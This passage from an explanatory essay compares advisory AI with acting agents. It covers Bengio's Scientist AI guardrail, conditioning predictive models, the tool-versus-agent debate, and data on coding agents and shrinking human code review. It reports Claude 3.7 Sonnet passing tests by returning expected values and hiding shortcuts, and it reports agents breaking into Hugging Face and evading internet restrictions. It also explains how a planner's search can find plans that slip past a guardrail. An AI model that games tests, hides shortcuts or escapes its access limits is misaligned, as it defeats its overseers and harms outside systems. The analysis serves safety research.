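Training a Scientist AI as large as today's leading models would cost billions of dollars. Wiblin reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026. Bengio replies that the approach need not cost more than ordinary training, because it can reuse the same network designs, training algorithms and much of the same data. But the projects he is comparing it with already have billions to spend. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, much more than before but still well short of what Bengio thinks a full-scale model would need.

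Bengio also expects Scientist AI to generalise better than current models because it would learn causes. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, but only comparing trained models can show whether Scientist AI generalises better.

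Even if the method works, it may arrive after companies have built very powerful agents by other means. One response is to first build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, which The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes as the immediate goal. It would have to predict the harm from an agent's proposed actions, but would not have to match the agent's other abilities. Predicting the harm from a complex action, though, may require nearly as much knowledge as the agent has.

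Bengio also responds that, with stakes this high, people should pursue several approaches even without a guarantee that any will work. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is not evidence that the system will be ready in time.

### When the scaffold becomes the agent

A scaffold that repeatedly uses the Predictor to help pick actions and then carries them out is an agent, like the robot systems with a planner. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. But they argue that its goals would be written in code that people can read and audit, whereas a language model trained with rewards may have goals that nobody specified. The robot planners with goal images share this advantage.

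Bengio told Wiblin that he now wants to build such an agent. It would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can show that it is safe. The 2026 paper does not cover such agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research.

The safety bound would be hard to extend to this case because it relies on harmful errors being rare and on nothing searching for them. A planner in effect searches for them when it looks for plans that achieve the goal and pass the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly passed one in 1,000 harmful plans, a planner that tried 10,000 of them would find about ten that pass. Bengio's answer to a related worry is that the same model would serve as both agent and guardrail, so neither would have a reason to trick the other.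 But a search can find the guardrail's errors without any attempt to deceive it.

An agent's planner would also search for actions that the definition of harm allows, including any that exploit its gaps. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They consider an imperfect definition acceptable in their design because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

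Leaving the actions to people does not entirely remove the problem. The critic of Scientist AI points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it predicted harm, or people could refuse to follow it. Either way, they would give up the most effective plan, the trade-off that Olah hoped better understanding might make unnecessary. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as one part of a wider system with independent verification and operational controls, which seems a more realistic role than replacing agents.

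### Choosing what to condition a predictor on

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a different way to get useful work from a predictor. It treats a language model as a predictor of text and examines what people could obtain by carefully choosing the conditions for its predictions. For example, someone might give the model the opening of a research paper by an excellent team and let it predict the rest. This requires neither contextualized data nor a new training method.

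One of the main concerns Hubinger and colleagues raised was that the model might predict text written by a dangerous AI. Suppose that AI systems write 1 per cent of the papers in a field. If one AI paper in ten reached the requested quality but only one human paper in 100,000 did, the model should assign a probability of about 99 per cent to the requested paper having an AI author. It would then predict what that AI would write, including anything meant to mislead the reader. Asking for better work makes this problem worse, much as asking a Decision Transformer for a very high return can lead it to select a gamble. Hubinger and colleagues suggested conditions that make a human author more likely, but expected the approach to become riskier as people asked for work further beyond human ability.

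Scientist AI would avoid part of this problem because people could ask it whether a claim is true instead of asking for the text an expert would write. But somebody still has to come up with the claim or the plan. Bengio and colleagues say that one can in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from their Predictor by asking it how likely each continuation of a text is. If the scaffold used these predictions to draft plans, the drafts would again depend on what kind of author the Predictor infers. The scaffold could then ask the Predictor to check each draft, which would help as long as the Predictor is better at finding a plan's flaws than the inferred author is at hiding them.

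## Software development: assistants that advise against agents that act

Scientist AI has no track record on real work yet, but programmers have used both assistants that advise and agents that act, often built on the same kinds of language model. Code completion suggests the next few lines and waits for the programmer to accept them. A chat assistant answers questions and drafts code, which the programmer then runs and corrects. A coding agent receives a task, edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the first coding assistant with these abilities appeared in 2024, and nearly all major AI providers released a coding agent in the spring of 2025.

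These products bear on the last of the three tests for planning from a predictor, which is whether good information lets people achieve what an agent would. People were arguing about that question long before coding agents existed. The products aren't evidence about interpretability tools, because they don't give people read-outs.

### The case for tools

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which wanted to build AI agents with safe goals. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought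 that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software and leave out the action. He rejected the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data, arguing that it could report which data it lacked and why they would help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the summary is much harder to produce than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an AI system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out how the protein will fold. Developers could reward the system for reports that lead to good results, but then a false report might score best if it led the user to do the right thing. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their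 fuel mixture without a person's approval.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) partly answers the problem of misleading reports. Developers can optimise advice for the results of following it without also optimising it to persuade people to follow it. More broadly, he proposes getting general ability from many AI services with bounded tasks, including the task of developing new services. Some of these services could be agents, but if together they can do everything people want, he sees no compelling reason to build a single self-modifying agent with broad goals.

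Drexler expects competition to push people into handing over fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. For strategy, quality matters more than speed, so people can keep control without falling behind: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." Even under time pressure, a person could choose from a short list of good options. He concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents, and that the services would make such agents easier to build.

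### The case for agents

Gwern, whose argument Olah mostly accepted, gives two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to expect agents to outcompete AIs that only advise. The first is economic. Under Amdahl's law, the other steps in a process limit how much speeding up one step helps. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed. The person may eventually also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes that the players' programs could exploit.

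Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because learning involves a series of decisions about what to compute, what to observe and which data to learn from. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. Someone who tests the version halfway along, then uses each result to choose the next version, will find the faulty change in 10 tests, while someone who has to choose every test in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it. Gwern also points out that records of expert work omit the mistakes that experts avoid, the same gap that caused problems for the taxi model trained on shortest routes.

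This reason is weaker when the choices are simple or few. An ordinary program can pick the next version to test, and people can design a medical trial themselves. The reason is strongest for work that takes thousands of observations, each chosen based on the last. Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, but this is true only if the agent reliably recognises when it should not act.

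Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that people who start with a tool could still end up with an agent. Suppose they ask the tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, though the plan might not be worded so openly. A commenter objected that a tool with a finite task would complete it and stop. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains.

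In programming, the step that Armstrong describes is small, because a model that writes code can also write the loop that runs its suggestions and returns the error messages. But developers did not need a tool to persuade them to take that step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book on the dangers of AI, gives the simpler explanation that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

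### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what programmers gained from each generation of tools. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with records of when those developers used AI. They then compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers. Their measure of coding activity was the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes. The last column below follows from their cumulative figures:

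| Tools in use | Total rise in commits | Rise from adding the newest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 40% | 40% |
| Completion and interactive agents | 140% | 71% |
| Both of these and autonomous agents | 180% | 17% |

Interactive agents, which work while a programmer directs them, brought the largest increase. Letting agents work on their own added much less. But newer tools also contain better language models, so these increases don't isolate the effect of letting software act. Some developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, and matching them with similar developers only partly corrects for this.

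The gains were smaller for finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks. From their data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A standard formula shows what such a low figure implies. If AI and people matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

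output = 1 / ∛( 0.5/*A*³ + 0.5/*H*³ ),

where *A* is the AI's contribution, *H* is the human contribution, and both begin at 1. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example.

| AI contribution | Human contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Raising the AI's contribution, *A*, by 180 per cent increases output by 24 per cent, and no further increase could take the gain above 26 per cent. This limit is a milder form of Amdahl's law. The result suggests that agents have taken over one part of software development and left people to do much of the rest, including deciding what is worth building and checking that it works.

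### When people can't keep up with the review

The strain is easiest to measure in checking. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set them a "2x" target. AI came to write about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

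The share of requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If these shares cover the same periods as the growth in volume, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Human reviewers had not become faster; the company kept pace by letting more requests bypass them. After the target took effect, requests written by AI took about 22 per cent longer from start to finish than comparable ones written by people.

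There was no sign of a surge in faulty code. Requests to undo an earlier change rose to 1.4 times their former level per developer, less than requests overall, which rose to 1.8 times. But developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer when they read less of the code.

Studies of public code also find little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found that 61 per cent had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed most of the rest, so people left a recorded review on about 16 per cent of all the requests. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged requests written by a person and an AI together had no outside review or comment. Requests from people with little previous involvement in the code were merged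 faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Many of them may have been easy tasks, which would make the light review more reasonable.

AI companies show the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed a smaller share of requests with traces of AI than of those without, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The share reviewed was lowest for a group labelled "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of this group's work in early 2024, before any AI-written requests could be detected, and the share later fell below 30 per cent. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40 per cent, so part of the decline came from a change in which projects were counted.

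Automated tests can't fully replace a human reviewer. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites Anthropic's own report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users also reported that it hid such shortcuts in other files. A read-out that exposed these shortcuts could save a reviewer a lot of time.

Code reviewers now use AI for advice. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 per cent had it draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it comment on its own. Interviews suggested that people adopted AI review because the volume of pull requests was growing.

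### How long an agent can work alone

The pressure on reviewers will probably grow, because agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

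By May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far beyond that the best agents can go. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the seven months cited in *Agentic Much?* is out of date.

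A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody will check. If a model with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every hour, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. A company that wants reliable results from a longer task therefore has to decide how often a person should check the work.

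### Approving a task with 200 steps

Suppose that a task has 200 steps, each dependent on the one before, and that an agent takes a minute over each. At every approval, a person needs two minutes to pick up the thread and half a minute for each new step. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that spoils everything after it. The person always notices a spoiled stretch of work, and the agent then redoes everything since the last approval. With an approval after every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is

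(200/*k*) × (*k* + 2 + 0.5*k*) / 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>.

The first factor is the number of stretches and the second is the time for one attempt at a stretch. Dividing by 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, the chance that a stretch contains no error, allows for repeated attempts. The table also gives the results for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors:

| Approval | Person's time, 1% errors | Total time, 1% errors | Person's time, 0.1% errors | Total time, 0.1% errors |
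|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 505 min | 707 min | 501 min | 701 min |
| After every tenth step | 155 min | 376 min | 141 min | 343 min |
| At the end only | 761 min | 2,254 min | 125 min | 369 min |

An agent is closest to being a tool when a person approves every step, but this takes a lot of time at either error rate. With a 1 per cent error rate, even an infinitely fast agent would reduce the total time by only 29 per cent. A pure adviser would take even longer, because the person would also have to carry out all 200 steps.

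How often a person should approve the agent's work depends on how reliable the agent is. If it gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, it completes all 200 steps without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time, so leaving approval to the end wastes most of its work. Approval after every tenth step takes a sixth of the total time. If the agent gets only 0.1 per cent of steps wrong, approval at the end takes less of the person's time than approval after every tenth step, and approval after every fiftieth step takes the least of the three, at about 114 minutes. So as agents improve, companies save money by checking their work less often, even if nobody decides that oversight has become unnecessary.

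Two of the example's assumptions favour late approval. A person reading 200 steps at once will probably miss some errors, and the example treats every error as only a loss of time. Restarting the task doesn't undo the harm if step 40 has already sent customers' records to the wrong address. People can deal with this by requiring approval before each irreversible step, even if approvals are far apart. But they have to know in advance which steps are irreversible, and the agent has to stop at them.

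### When agents exceed their instructions

In 2026, some agents exceeded their limits. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (AFP, 2026, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*). In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

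These incidents harm both the companies that build agents, which lose training time and delay products, and outsiders whose systems the agents break into. Counts of commits and releases don't measure either harm. The incidents also weaken Gwern's claim that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since these agents acted when they should have held back.

Unauthorised attacks by coding agents don't show that advice would have been better for ordinary programming. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents as of 1 December. The total adds commits to pull requests, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that such attacks are rare compared with routine use. A rare attack can still outweigh many small gains if it does enough harm, and the harm depends largely on what the agent can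 access.

### Where advice is enough

Advice is enough when people have few decisions to make, can check a suggestion in much less time than it took to produce, and lose little by waiting. Choosing a database for a new product meets these conditions. An assistant can set out the options and the team can spend a week discussing them, since a week's delay does little harm compared with years of using the wrong database. Deciding whether to release a product and approving the deletion of old records are similar. Hubinger expected microscope AI to compete on decisions like these, which resemble Drexler's strategic choices.

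Advice also suits some smaller jobs. A programmer who knows exactly what a function should do can quickly judge a suggested version, so code completion saves time and leaves every decision to the programmer. Completion alone came with a 40 per cent rise in commits, a substantial gain for a tool that only makes suggestions.

People with an adviser could often match an agent's results on long chains of small steps, but at several times the cost. Examples include updating hundreds of files for a new version of a library and tracking down a fault that appears only under heavy load, where each test determines the next. An agent can do such work on a copy of the code, with no access to customers' data or the internet, and a person can approve the result before it affects anyone. These precautions limit the damage only if the isolation holds, which it did not in the Hugging Face case. Advice doesn't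 help when someone has to stop an attack within seconds. In that situation, a narrow program with a fixed set of permitted responses may be safer than a general agent.

Most projects contain both kinds of work, so teams often have to choose where to put the adviser. In the formula for AI and human effort, doubling the human contribution raised output from 1.24 to 2.27, while unlimited further help from AI raised it only to 1.26. AI that helps people understand and judge an agent's work may therefore be worth more than another agent. LawZero has a related role in mind for Scientist AI, as a guardrail that predicts the harm from an agent's proposed actions. But a company under pressure can more easily avoid the bottleneck by merging code that no one has read.
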